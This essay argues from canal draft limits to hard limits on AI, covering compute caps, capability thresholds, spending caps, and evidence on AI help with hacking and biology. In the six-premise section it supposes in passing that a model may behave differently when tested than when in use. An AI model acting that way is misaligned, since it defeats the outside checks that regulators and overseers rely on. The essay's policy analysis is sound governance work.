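# Ship draft limits as a model for hard limits on deployed AI systems

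## How draft limits work, and the argument for copying them

A draft limit is the greatest depth to which a ship may sit in the water at a particular port, canal or channel at a given time. The waterway's operator calculates the limit from the available depth, publishes it, and can turn away a ship that sits deeper. The practice is old and routine, which is part of its appeal as a model for artificial intelligence (AI). A canal authority's staff can check a ship's draft by looking at the hull, so they don't have to rely on what the captain tells them, whereas much of what regulators know about an AI system comes from the company that built it. Whether AI regulators could copy the arrangement depends on several facts about ships and water that sailors take for granted.

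### Draft, clearance and the load line

A ship's draft is the vertical distance from the waterline to the lowest point of its hull, and it increases as cargo is loaded. Scales of numbers are painted on both sides of the hull near the bow and stern, and often midway along. Anyone who can see where the water meets a scale can read the draft there. The bow and stern readings often differ because few ships float perfectly level, and sailors call this difference trim.

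The water left between the lowest point of the hull and the bottom is the under-keel clearance. In its simplest form the sum is:

under-keel clearance = charted depth + height of tide − draft

If the charted depth is 15 metres and the tide adds 1 metre, a ship with a draft of 14 metres has 2 metres of water beneath it. When the ship moves through a shallow channel, water flowing under the hull lowers the pressure there and the ship sinks slightly, an effect known as squat. Waves, chart errors and a badly judged turn can reduce the clearance further. Ports therefore keep a margin between the limit and the point where harm begins.

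A draft limit applies to a particular place, and people often confuse it with a load line. A load line is a mark on the hull showing how deeply the crew may legally load the ship, wherever it sails. It is meant to keep enough of the hull above the water for the ship to survive heavy seas, so it matters however deep the water is.

The history of the load line warns designers of limits that a limit can be compulsory and easy to read while the people it restricts still choose where to set it. Britain made the mark compulsory in 1876, after a campaign by the politician Samuel Plimsoll, but the law let shipowners set its height according to how deeply they intended to load the ship for that voyage. Parliament did not put the height under the control of the Board of Trade, a government department, until the 1890s, well over a decade later.

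### One ship through the canal

The Panama Canal is a good place to see how a draft limit works. Ships rise through locks to Gatun Lake, an artificial freshwater lake about 26 metres above sea level, sail across it and descend through more locks on the other side. A lock is a chamber with gates at each end. The ship enters, the gates close, and water flows in or out until the ship is level with the next stretch. Each passage sends some of the lake's water out to sea, and only rain replaces it. In a dry year the lake falls, leaving less water under each ship's hull.

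Suppose a container ship loading in Asia for the east coast of the United States will reach Panama in January 2027. It is too wide for the canal's older locks and must use the larger Neopanamax locks. Its cargo planners start with the published draft limit. Schuler (2026), in *Panama Canal Cuts Draft Limit After Record-Low November Rainfall*, reported that the maximum draft for those locks will drop from 50 feet to 49 feet (14.94 metres) on December 27, so they plan for 49 feet.

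That figure refers to tropical fresh water, meaning the warm, saltless water of the lake, and here the loading gets fiddly. Fresh water is less dense than sea water, so a ship has to push more of it aside to stay afloat, and sits deeper. For a hull shaped like a box the correction is a ratio of densities:

draft in the lake = draft at sea × (density of sea water ÷ density of lake water)

Typical sea water has a density of 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre and Gatun Lake about 995, so a box-shaped hull drawing 14.50 metres at sea would draw about 14.93 metres in the lake. It would be well within the limit at the loading port but have only a centimetre to spare in the lake. A change in trim could use up that centimetre. The Panama Canal Authority's *Vessel Requirements* (2025) warns that moving into fresh water often alters the trim of large ships by 7.5 to 10 centimetres towards the bow. The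 size of the density correction is about right for real hulls, though ships' officers work from tables made for their own vessel.

Our container ship's draft must not exceed the smallest of three limits: the published limit, the maximum the canal has approved for that particular ship, and the maximum its load line allows.

The master, the licensed officer most people call the captain, is responsible for getting all this right on board. The Panama Canal Authority's *Communication on Transit Activities* (2026) requires the ship's side to declare its condition in the canal's online system 96 hours before arrival, including its draft in both salt and fresh water. False, incomplete or late information can lead to fines, a closer inspection or the loss of the passage. At this stage, the Authority knows the ship's current draft only from its declared state, meaning what the crew and their agents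 have reported.

At the canal, the ship takes on a pilot, a mariner with detailed knowledge of that stretch of water, for the passage through. Maritime Professional (2013), citing the canal's navigation rules of that time, reported that every ship must take a pilot, who controls its navigation and movement. At the locks, canal staff read the draft from outside and give the ship the figure through the pilot. This figure is the ship's measured state, meaning its state as measured by someone independent of the operator. If the figure is within the limit, the ship goes through. Otherwise, the Panama Canal Authority can refuse it under *Agreement No. 360* (2019), the regulation on navigation in canal waters.

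### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A deployed AI system is a model and its surrounding software in real use outside the developer's tests, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. The developer, who trained the model, and the operator, who runs the system, are often separate companies, like a shipyard and a shipping line. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running code or placing orders. For example, a system that reads a factory's stock records and reorders parts through suppliers' ordering pages without asking is an agent.

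Two sorts of limit could apply to such systems. A capability limit restricts what a system is able to do. For example, a rule could bar companies from offering the public a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An action limit restricts what a system is permitted or enabled to do, whatever its abilities. For example, the factory's payment service could decline any order above $500 from the purchasing agent, even if the agent can fill in an order for $50,000.

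The capability limit and the spending cap are different enough that the comparison with ships could hold for one and fail for the other. Someone enforcing the capability limit has to find out what the model can do, usually by testing it. The spending cap is a setting in a payment service, so an enforcer has to check that setting and can send a $501 order to see whether it goes through.

Draft fits neither definition neatly. It is a condition of the ship that a crew can change in an afternoon by taking off containers. In that respect, an action limit is more like draft, because an operator can usually tighten a permission in minutes. A model's abilities are more like the width of a hull, because the builder settled them earlier and an operator who finds them too great has few quick remedies.

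People who call for "hard limits" on AI can mean something like a draft limit or something like a load line. A hospital that decides what any AI system may do on its own network is setting something like a draft limit, because the rule applies to one place and reflects what that place can withstand. A national law that limits a model's capabilities wherever it runs is closer to a load line.

### Fixed, published and externally checked

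Three properties make the canal's limit a hard one, and each word needs a definition.

A limit is fixed if it applies to every operator alike and stays where it is until the authority openly changes it. The canal, for example, lowered its Neopanamax limit over the summer of 2026, put it back to 50 feet in November, and by Schuler's account cut it again less than a month later. But an operator cannot get another six inches for its own ship by arguing that the voyage is important. Even Panama falls a little short of this ideal, since the Panama Canal Authority may expressly authorize a ship that fails the requirements to go through. That exception is at least visible, and the ship's side must first sign a document accepting liability for any damage.

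A limit is published if those who must obey it can read the exact figure before they commit themselves. The Panama Canal Authority's *Adjustment to the Maximum Allowable Draft in the Neopanamax Locks* (2026), an August advisory that later ones have replaced, shows how little this takes. In two pages addressed to all shipping agents, owners and operators, the authority listed the locks, the new maximum draft in metres and feet, the kind of water and the starting date, which was three weeks away. Operators could not have worked out how heavily to load a ship from a public promise to keep ships "safely loaded".

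A limit is externally checked when someone who does not work for the operator directly measures what it restricts. Reading the operator's paperwork is not enough, even if the operator completed it honestly. An outsider's certificate from last year is not enough either, unless there is good reason to think that nothing has changed since.

### The argument in six premises

The comparison between draft limits and AI limits does not seem to have a standard published form. The version below is reconstructed from how the canal's rules work, and is meant to state everything that must be true for the canal's method to succeed.

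1. One measurable quantity tracks the danger.
2. Its safe value can be derived from the surroundings, with a margin.
3. The limit can be published in advance and changed by rule.
4. Outsiders can measure the quantity without trusting the operator.
5. The reading stays true until the next check.
6. Every system must pass a gate where someone can refuse it.

If all six premises are true of some kind of AI system, an authority could hold that system to a limit as the canal holds a ship, without relying on the operator's word. The argument does not require AI systems to resemble ships in any other way. To object to it, a critic has to show that at least one premise is false, or that it is true of ships for a reason that does not apply to AI.

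The first premise requires only one good quantity for each danger. Draft tracks the danger of touching the bottom, but not of fire or engine failure. The Panama Canal Authority has separate limits for length, width, height, sideways lean and the view from the bridge, and together these make up an operating envelope, the set of conditions within which a ship may operate. For AI systems, a spending cap tracks financial loss quite closely, but how well a score on a test of hacking skill tracks the danger of hacking depends on the quality of the test.

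The canal can calculate the largest safe draft by subtracting the surveyed elevation of the bottom and a chosen safety margin from the measured height of the lake. The factory can set a limit for its purchasing agent in a similar way, by asking how large a mistaken order it could absorb, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how much hacking ability the world's software can withstand.

Publication seems the easiest premise to satisfy, since any authority can publish a number, but it is harder to set a rule for changing that number. Shipping lines can plan around a changing draft limit because they know it depends on the lake's water level. An AI limit that changed whenever a committee changed its mind, or whenever a large company wanted to release a new product, would not be much of a constraint, even if it were public.

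Outsiders can reliably measure a ship's draft because the scale is on the outside of the hull and the ship floats at the same depth whether or not anyone is looking. Both conditions could fail for an AI model, because its developer controls access to it and it may behave differently when tested than when in use.

Ships and AI agents also differ in how they can change after an inspection. A crossing takes part of a day, during which the crew has no practical way to load another thousand tonnes. Burning fuel makes the ship lighter, so the changes that do occur mostly make it safer. An operator can connect an AI agent to a new tool an hour after an inspection, and that change can easily make the agent less safe.

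The last premise concerns the gate, a point that every ship or system must pass and where someone can refuse it. At Panama, the gate is the lock. A master who dislikes the draft limit can sail around South America, but the ship then avoids the canal's shallow water too, so the canal loses only the toll. An AI model can bypass inspection and still be dangerous. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that define the model, anyone with suitable computers can run it without passing an inspector, and whatever danger it carries remains. An action limit can sometimes provide a gate. The factory's payment service will decline the $50,000 order no matter who trained the model or where it runs, provided that the agent has no other way to pay.

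## What is limited, and how the number is set

Draft is convenient to limit because the depth of a hull and the depth of a channel are both lengths, so an authority can subtract one from the other to find the clearance. A comparable AI limit would need a measurable quantity that tracks the danger, and a safe value, with a margin, that someone could derive from the surroundings. Ships meet both conditions, though with more guesswork than a single published figure suggests.

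### The canal's subtraction

The Panama Canal Authority's 2025 vessel requirements allow a draft of 15.24 metres (50 feet) in the Neopanamax locks when Gatun Lake stands at 25.91 metres (85 feet) or higher. That leaves at least 1.52 metres (5 feet) of water between the ship and the canal's "critical elevations", the high spots on the bottom. The maximum draft seems to be the same in 2026, since Schuler described November's return to 50 feet as a return to full draft.

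Anyone can work backwards from these figures to the height of the bottom:

25.91 − 15.24 − 1.52 = 9.15 metres

The worst high spot therefore lies no higher than about 9.15 metres on the scale that the Authority uses for the lake. For any lake level below 25.91 metres, the limit follows by subtraction:

draft limit = lake level − 9.15 − 1.52

If a drought lowers the lake by 0.61 metres (2 feet), to 25.30 metres, the limit becomes 14.63 metres (48 feet). That limit applied in September 2026 under the Panama Canal Authority's *Additional Measures to Address Reduced Precipitation in the Canal Watershed* (2026). The permitted draft falls by the full 0.61 metres, and the margin does not change. The margin is a round 5 feet, which looks more like accumulated judgment than the result of a calculation.

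The lake level used in the calculation is partly a forecast. According to Ship & Bunker's *Panama Canal to Cut Neopanamax Draft Limit Later This Month* (2026), Gatun Lake stood at 86.29 feet on December 4, more than a foot above the level that allows the full 50 feet. Yet the subtraction above shows that the 49-foot limit due on December 27 corresponds to a lake level of 84 feet. The Authority was basing the limit on the level it expected when ships arrived.

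A crew bound for a 14.63-metre limit also has to correct for fresh water, since a box-shaped hull that draws 14.20 metres at sea will draw about 14.62 metres in the lake. Losing two feet (0.61 metres) of draft to a lower lake would reduce the cargo of a box-shaped hull 366 metres long and 49 metres wide by about 10,900 tonnes. A real hull tapers and would lose less, but shipping lines still have good reason to care whether the margin is larger than necessary.

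Three maximum drafts apply to a ship, and the lake determines only one of them. The canal authority also approves a maximum for each vessel that accounts for the curve where the hull's bottom meets its sides, because a ship lying against a lock wall could strike the sloping part of the wall with that curve even with plenty of water under its keel. The load line certificate adds a maximum average draft. The ship must stay within the lowest of the three, so if they are 14.63, 14.80 and 14.40 metres, it may sit no deeper than 14.40. The lowest applies because each maximum guards against a different accident, and extra water in the channel doesn't protect a hull that sits too low in the waves.

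The margin also varies from place to place. Ships using the canal's older, smaller locks keep the same 1.52 metres over the high spots in the channel, but only 0.50 metres over one lock's sill, the raised threshold beneath its gate. The Authority doesn't explain this difference in its requirements. Speed is a likely reason, because ships enter locks slowly and a ship sits deeper the faster it moves.

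### What the margin has to absorb

How far squat lowers a moving ship depends on its speed, length, draft and fullness of shape, and on the depth and contours of the bottom. The ship may also tip towards the bow or stern, which lowers that end further.

Engineers have measured squat closely on the St. Lawrence Seaway, the chain of locks and channels between Montreal and Lake Erie. The St. Lawrence Seaway Management Corporation's *Draught Information System for the St. Lawrence Seaway* (2011) contains formulas, drawn from measurements of ships under way, for different types of ship and channel. For a traditional laker, a cargo ship built for the Great Lakes, crossing a shallow lake, the formula is:

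S = −0.0001007V⁴ + 0.002602V³ − 0.016014V² + 0.0429744V

S is the squat in metres and V is the ship's speed through the water in knots. At 5 knots the ship sinks about 8 centimetres, and at 10 knots about 42 centimetres, so doubling the speed multiplies the squat by more than five. The corporation warns that the formulas hold only for the waters in which engineers established them.

One revision of the document contained a typing error, 0.0116014 in place of 0.016014. At 10 knots the mistyped formula gives 86 centimetres, about twice the right answer. The error was by chance on the safe side, and the corporation later printed a correction. Printing the whole formula, not just the final limit, gives outsiders a chance to catch such mistakes.

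A much worse set of errors put the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 on the rocks off Massachusetts on August 7, 1992, with 2,827 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Grounding of Passenger Vessel Queen Elizabeth 2 on 7 August 1992* contains enough figures to do the clearance sum three ways, here in feet:

| | Master's assumptions | Prudent assumptions, according to the investigators | Conditions at the first rock |
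|---|---|---|---|
| Depth before tide | 40 | 40 | 34.2 |
| Tide | + 2 | + 0.5 | + 0.8 |
| Draft at rest | − 32 | − 32 | − 32.3 |
| Squat | − 1 to 1.5 | − 3.2 | − 2.7 or more |
| Clearance | 8 to 9 | about 5 | none |

The ship had left late, and the master, with the pilot's agreement, had raised its speed to about 25 knots to reach New York on time. Published guidance warned of squat of around a tenth of a ship's draft at only 10 knots, but nobody had given the crew figures for their own hull. The master expected the stern to sink more than the bow, but the damage suggests that the bow was lower when the ship struck.

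A more careful calculation alone would not have prevented the accident on that course at that speed. The investigators' more cautious calculation still gives about 5 feet of clearance because it relies on the chart. The soundings on the chart came from a 1939 survey whose lines ran 400 metres apart in that area, and the rocks lay between the lines. The charts in use did not give the survey's date. A new survey after the accident found an even shallower spot about 300 metres from the first rock, with barely enough water for the ship to float over it at rest.

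The master's assumptions were wrong by a combined total of at least 8 feet, well over the 5-foot margin that the Panama Canal Authority keeps. A canal can use a smaller margin because its operator maintains one channel and knows where the high spots are. A margin covers the errors that someone has thought about, plus a little more, so it gives poor protection against a rock that nobody has found. Anyone setting a margin for an AI system therefore has to ask how thoroughly people have searched for its unknown hazards.

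Ships with better information can also be allowed to use part of the margin. The St. Lawrence Seaway Management Corporation's *Maximum Permissible Draft* (2026) allows ships between Montreal and Lake Ontario a draft of up to 8.08 metres, plus up to 7 centimetres if they carry an approved and working Draft Information System. The system combines a detailed map of the bottom with the water level, the ship's position and speed, and the squat formula for that type of ship. It displays the clearance ahead for at least the next six minutes of travel or the ship's stopping distance, whichever is longer.

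The St. Lawrence Seaway Management Corporation's *General Notice* (2026) allows the extra 7 centimetres only if the system's licence is active, an officer trained to use it is on the bridge, and the ship has up-to-date charts and a working bow thruster, a sideways propeller that helps it steer. The corporation audits ships at random. On the American side, the Great Lakes St. Lawrence Seaway Development Corporation's *Seaway Regulations and Rules* (2026) also requires an approved ship to send in a checklist each season, at least 96 hours before its first passage. If the system fails while the ship is deeper than the ordinary limit, the crew must tell traffic control immediately.

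The extra draft allowed to ships with approved monitoring lets a box-shaped hull 220 metres long and 23 metres wide carry about 350 tonnes more cargo. The concession is small, and the Seaway's operators can express it in the same unit as the limit. An AI regulator could offer something similar to companies with approved monitoring, but it would first need a unit for its own limit.

### What an AI limit would count

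The nearest thing to a scale painted on the hull is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a rough estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before buying any computer time.

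Two important laws use compute in this way. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose such a risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

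Both numbers are thresholds for extra duties, not caps. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP takes on more duties, but the training itself breaks neither law. The closest maritime parallel is a rule that ships over a certain length must carry a pilot. People sometimes mistakenly cite these thresholds as proof that governments already limit the size of AI models.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Training could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and a running system could use no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The cap on running speed matters because a trained model can often do better work if it computes for longer, and because an operator with enough computers can run many copies at once. At the maximum permitted speed, a system would take about 116 days to perform as many operations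 as the largest permitted training run. Aguirre wants to keep developers from building systems that combine great intelligence, breadth and independence.

These figures are round powers of ten, and they seem to reflect a judgment about which models to cover. That judgment may be sensible, but nobody reached it by measuring what the world can withstand and subtracting a margin, the way a draft limit is calculated from a lake level.

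Compute is also an uneven guide to danger. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a specialised biology model could be worrying with a thousandth of the compute. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Draft doesn't have this problem, because two ships that draw 14 metres need the same depth of water at rest, whatever their cargo.

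### Thresholds that describe abilities

AI companies have mostly tried to describe the danger directly. Their frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do, and pair them with the precautions the company will take if it can do them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

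In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what those people could have done with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

These definitions are more likely than compute to track the danger, because they name it. They also refer to the model's surroundings. How hardened a target is depends on the target, and the tools of 2021 are a fixed baseline, like the reference level from which a chart measures depth. But the definitions lack a scale. No instrument measures "meaningful", and two honest assessors could put the same model on different sides of the line. Testers have to turn the words into exams and exercises, and whoever picks the pass mark sets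 much of the limit.

Crossing a capability threshold usually doesn't prevent a model's release, either. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and released it in July 2025 with extra safeguards. The Seaway similarly allows ships with better equipment a deeper draft, but its operators know how much extra depth they are allowing. OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were enough for an ability it could describe only in words.

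Some action limits do much better. Suppose the factory with the purchasing agent can absorb $20,000 in mistaken orders a week and wants to keep $5,000 of that in reserve. If its payment service accepts at most 30 orders a week from the agent, the cap on each order is:

(20,000 − 5,000) ÷ 30 = $500

The calculation has the same form as the canal's, with both the danger and the limit in dollars, but it covers only the cost of the orders. A $40 order for the wrong chemical could do far more than $40 of damage, so the factory would need a separate limit on what the agent may buy.

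### What corresponds to the depth of the water

For hacking, the state of the world's defences corresponds to the depth of the water. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) covered a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were quicker, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used old methods, and the centre judged that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

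The comparison with ship draft holds in one respect. An organisation can withstand a certain amount of AI-assisted hacking, as a harbour has a certain depth, and it can increase that amount by improving its defences, as a port can dredge. An organisation that installs updates promptly and protects its passwords can withstand a good deal more than a careless one. In principle, someone could test both and measure how much each can withstand.

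But a ship follows one route, and the shallowest point on that route limits its draft. A publicly released model can be used against any network, from a well-run bank's to that of a dental practice that last updated its software in 2019. A national capability limit low enough to protect the dental practice would rule out cheap models that are already in circulation, while a limit set for the bank would leave the practice exposed. A limit set for the average network would give false assurance, because weaker networks would still be exposed, just as a ship loaded for a channel's average depth can run aground where the channel is shallower.

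The British finding is also a problem for capability thresholds. If the harm comes from attackers doing familiar things faster and more often, a model can add to it without being able to break into a hardened target. A threshold based on the hardest thing a model can do will miss the damage done by easy things in bulk. A limit on the number of attempts from one account might address that danger better, though it would not apply to attackers who run an open model on their own computers.

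A regulator could set limits locally instead of using one number for the whole world. For example, a hospital authority could test its own hospitals and set rules for the AI systems that connect to them. This local approach resembles a ship draft limit and is much more plausible than a universal limit. However, it doesn't protect a hospital from a model that someone else runs. Unlike the bottom of a canal, hackers also actively search for the weakest point.

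In biology, researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps a scientist can use to produce a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

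This is close to what a limit-setter would want to know, because it measures what people managed to do rather than how well a model answered questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. Novices with AI help, who still had to do the lab work by hand, did much worse than that score would suggest if it were taken as a measure of danger.

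The trial does not establish that AI gives novices little help, because so few people in either group finished that a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI hindered novices, and the high end that it more than doubled their chances of success. If a canal's depth survey were this uncertain, its draft limit would need a very large safety margin.

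The trial's results were also soon out of date, the same complaint made about the 1939 chart. The participants used models from the middle of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By December 2026 developers had released several more generations. A trial like this takes months of laboratory time, so a regulator who waited for one before setting each limit would always be relying on results from older models.

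### A fixed number while methods improve

Compute avoids that delay, since a developer knows the figure in advance. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is above Aguirre's training cap, would then fit under it.

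Recent evidence suggests that the pace may have picked up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used figures published by OpenAI to calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

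That is the opposite of what standard scaling laws would suggest. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to compute. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Because α is small, each cut in loss takes a much larger multiple of compute than the last. Progress should therefore slow unless spending rises ever faster or methods improve.

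METR's finding doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from better methods, because OpenAI may also have used far more compute, which a compute cap would catch. But to the extent that the company learned to get more from each operation, a fixed cap has become looser. The figures also come from one company's models predicting that company's own code, and a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into skill at hacking or biology. Still, a regulator who set a cap in 2025 assuming steady progress would have good reason to review it.

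The best defense of compute is that a regulator needs a starting point and everything else comes too late, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as a first filter because it is fairly easy to estimate, it rises with a model's general abilities when methods are equal, and large amounts of it require chips and electricity that are hard to hide. They recommended using it to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a model needs.

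This argument is a persuasive defence of the European and Californian thresholds. When a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and regulators can add other criteria to find small but dangerous models. The argument is less helpful to someone who wants a hard cap, because a cap in the wrong place either forbids something useful or allows something dangerous, and no later examination corrects the mistake.

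A supporter of caps can answer that an imprecise number is tolerable if it is low enough. The Queen Elizabeth 2 would have been safe, despite its bad chart, on a course several miles further out to sea. A very large margin can make up for a poor survey, and if the danger is terrible enough, avoiding it may be worth the lost benefits. But the margin shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a cap set a hundred times below the danger point will lose its whole margin in about four and a half years, and sooner if better methods explain much of the acceleration at OpenAI.

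## Publishing the limit and changing it

A compute cap loses its safety margin as methods improve, so whoever sets one will have to revise it. The Panama Canal Authority changed the draft limit for the Neopanamax locks six times between July and November 2026, and a seventh change is due on December 27. Each limit holds only until the next notice, but shipping lines can accept this because the Authority also publishes the rules it follows when changing the limit.

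### The canal's rules for a change

Under its 2025 vessel requirements, the Panama Canal Authority lowers the Neopanamax draft limit in steps of 6 inches (15.24 centimetres) when Gatun Lake falls too low for the full 50 feet. It bases the cuts on computer forecasts of rain and lake level, and gives three weeks' notice "when possible". A container ship takes roughly three weeks to sail from China to Panama, so a crew that checks the notices before loading will seldom be surprised by a new limit on arrival.

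Some ships will already be at sea when the canal authority announces a new limit. If a ship loaded to the old limit before the announcement, the authority lets it through unless safety considerations prevent it. A ship that loads after the announcement may exceed the new limit by at most 6 inches, and the authority may make its crew shift or unload cargo. This tolerance is slightly larger than the usual change of trim in fresh water, which may be part of the reason for it.

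For example, the Authority announced on December 2 that the limit would drop to 49 feet on December 27. Suppose three ships arrive on December 28. The first finished loading on December 1 with a draft of 50 feet, and it can rely on the waiver. The second loaded to 49 feet 4 inches on December 5, which is within the tolerance, though its crew may have to move cargo. The third loaded to 49 feet 8 inches that same day, which is too deep, so the Authority can refuse it.

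The waiver reduces the safety margin. When the lake is just high enough for a 49-foot limit, a ship drawing 50 feet has 4 feet of water between its keel and the canal's high spots instead of 5. The Authority can accept this because it knows how much margin it is giving up and the ship will be out of the canal in a day or so.

The European Union's AI Act also includes a waiver. Developers who put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply with the Act. This is reasonable for companies that trained their models before the rules applied, but the waiver lasts two years, and nobody can measure how much of the safety margin it uses up.

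### From 50 feet to 48 and back

The canal began the summer of 2026 at its full 50 feet. In May the Authority had said that it would need no restrictions that year, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Panama Canal Reduces Maximum Vessel Draft for Neopanamax Locks* (2026). It changed its mind within weeks, as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that usually brings dry weather to Panama, began to look likely. The changes that followed were these:

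| Announced | New limit | Planned start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | 49.5 ft (15.09 m) | July 3 | Took effect |
| July 1 | 49 ft (14.94 m) | July 24 | Took effect |
| July 1 | 48.5 ft (14.78 m) | August 15 | Took effect |
| August 5 | 48 ft (14.63 m) | August 26 | Postponed to September 2 |
| August 5 | 47.5 ft (14.48 m) | September 3 | Postponed twice, never took effect |
| September 28 | 49 ft (14.94 m) | At once | Took effect |
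| November 9 | 50 ft (15.24 m) | At once | Took effect |
| December 2 | 49 ft (14.94 m) | December 27 | Pending |

The limit in force on December 5, 2026 is therefore 50 feet.

The Panama Canal Authority's first notice, *Draft adjustment in the Neopanamax Locks* (2026), gave operators 29 days' warning of the first cut. The Authority announced the next two cuts together, which The Maritime Executive's *Panama Canal Plans Two More Decreases in Neopanamax Draft Levels* described as an attempt to act early and avoid the disruption of the previous drought. In August the Authority reported that rainfall since May had been 34% below average and the flow of water into the canal's lakes 44% below. But the lake was holding up better than the Authority had feared, so in the same advisory it postponed the two cuts it had announced two weeks earlier and reduced the number of daily passages instead.

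The 47.5-foot limit never took effect. On September 4, the Panama Canal Authority's *Postponement of Maximum Authorized Draft Adjustment in the Neopanamax Locks* (2026) announced a second postponement and gave no new date. Rain then refilled the lake enough to raise the limit to 49 feet, as Newsroom Panama's *Panama Canal Increases Daily Transits to 33* (2026) reported. Six weeks later the limit returned to 50 feet, according to Schuler's *Panama Canal Raises Daily Transit Capacity as Water Conditions Improve* (2026).

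Every cut came with at least 21 days' notice, while both increases took effect immediately. Operators need no warning of an increase, because a ship loaded for a 48-foot limit also meets a 49-foot one. The usual step is half a foot, but December's cut is a full foot.

The Panama Canal Authority doesn't guarantee the three weeks either. In its August 5 advisory, it promised only a reasonable effort and warned that the weather was changing faster than it had expected and that the timing of future announcements would depend on conditions.

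Operators also get a forecast that extends well past the notice period. *巴拿马运河或于明年初再减船舶通行名额* (Li, 2026) reports that the canal's administrator, Ilya Espino, said the Authority had told the industry to expect a limit of about 13.41 metres (44 feet) by the end of the 2027 dry season. By the canal's subtraction, that limit corresponds to a lake level of 79 feet. The forecast is not binding, but a shipping line can use it when deciding which ships to send through Panama in April.

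Outsiders can also check the reasons for a change. According to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Canal Cuts Neopanamax Draft After Driest November on Record* (2026), the watershed received 75 millimetres of rain in November, compared with an average of 415 and a previous record low of 150. A shipping line that suspected the Authority of cutting the limit to push up prices could check the rainfall data. When an AI company changes a threshold, outsiders usually have only the company's explanation.

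### Two limits that crews misunderstood

A port can publish a limit that never reaches the people who need it. The Nautical Institute's *Unpublished draught restrictions lead to grounding* (2013) describes a ship that took on 5,000 tonnes of tallow, along with fuel, over about 25 hours. The official chart showed 11.83 metres of water at the berth, and the crew finished loading at a draft of 9.70 metres, which apparently left more than 2 metres to spare. Then they noticed the ship was leaning slightly to port. They lowered a weighted line over each side and found the starboard side was resting on the bottom.

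The port authority had restricted drafts at that berth to 9.44 metres. The restriction was on the pilots' website, but no one had put it in a Notice to Mariners, the official bulletin that gives crews corrections to their charts. The pilot, the ship's agent and the harbour authorities didn't mention it, and no one raised it at the terminal's safety meeting before loading. The agent had at least a partial excuse, since the ship might have gone to any of three berths when the agent was first in touch with it.

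So the limit was public, but people had to know where to look for it. A business that builds a product on another company's AI model can end up in the same position as that crew. The developer may have tested the model for one use and advised against another in a long technical document that the people configuring the product never open. A good publication rule has to specify the channel as well as the number, and make a particular person responsible for passing the limit on.

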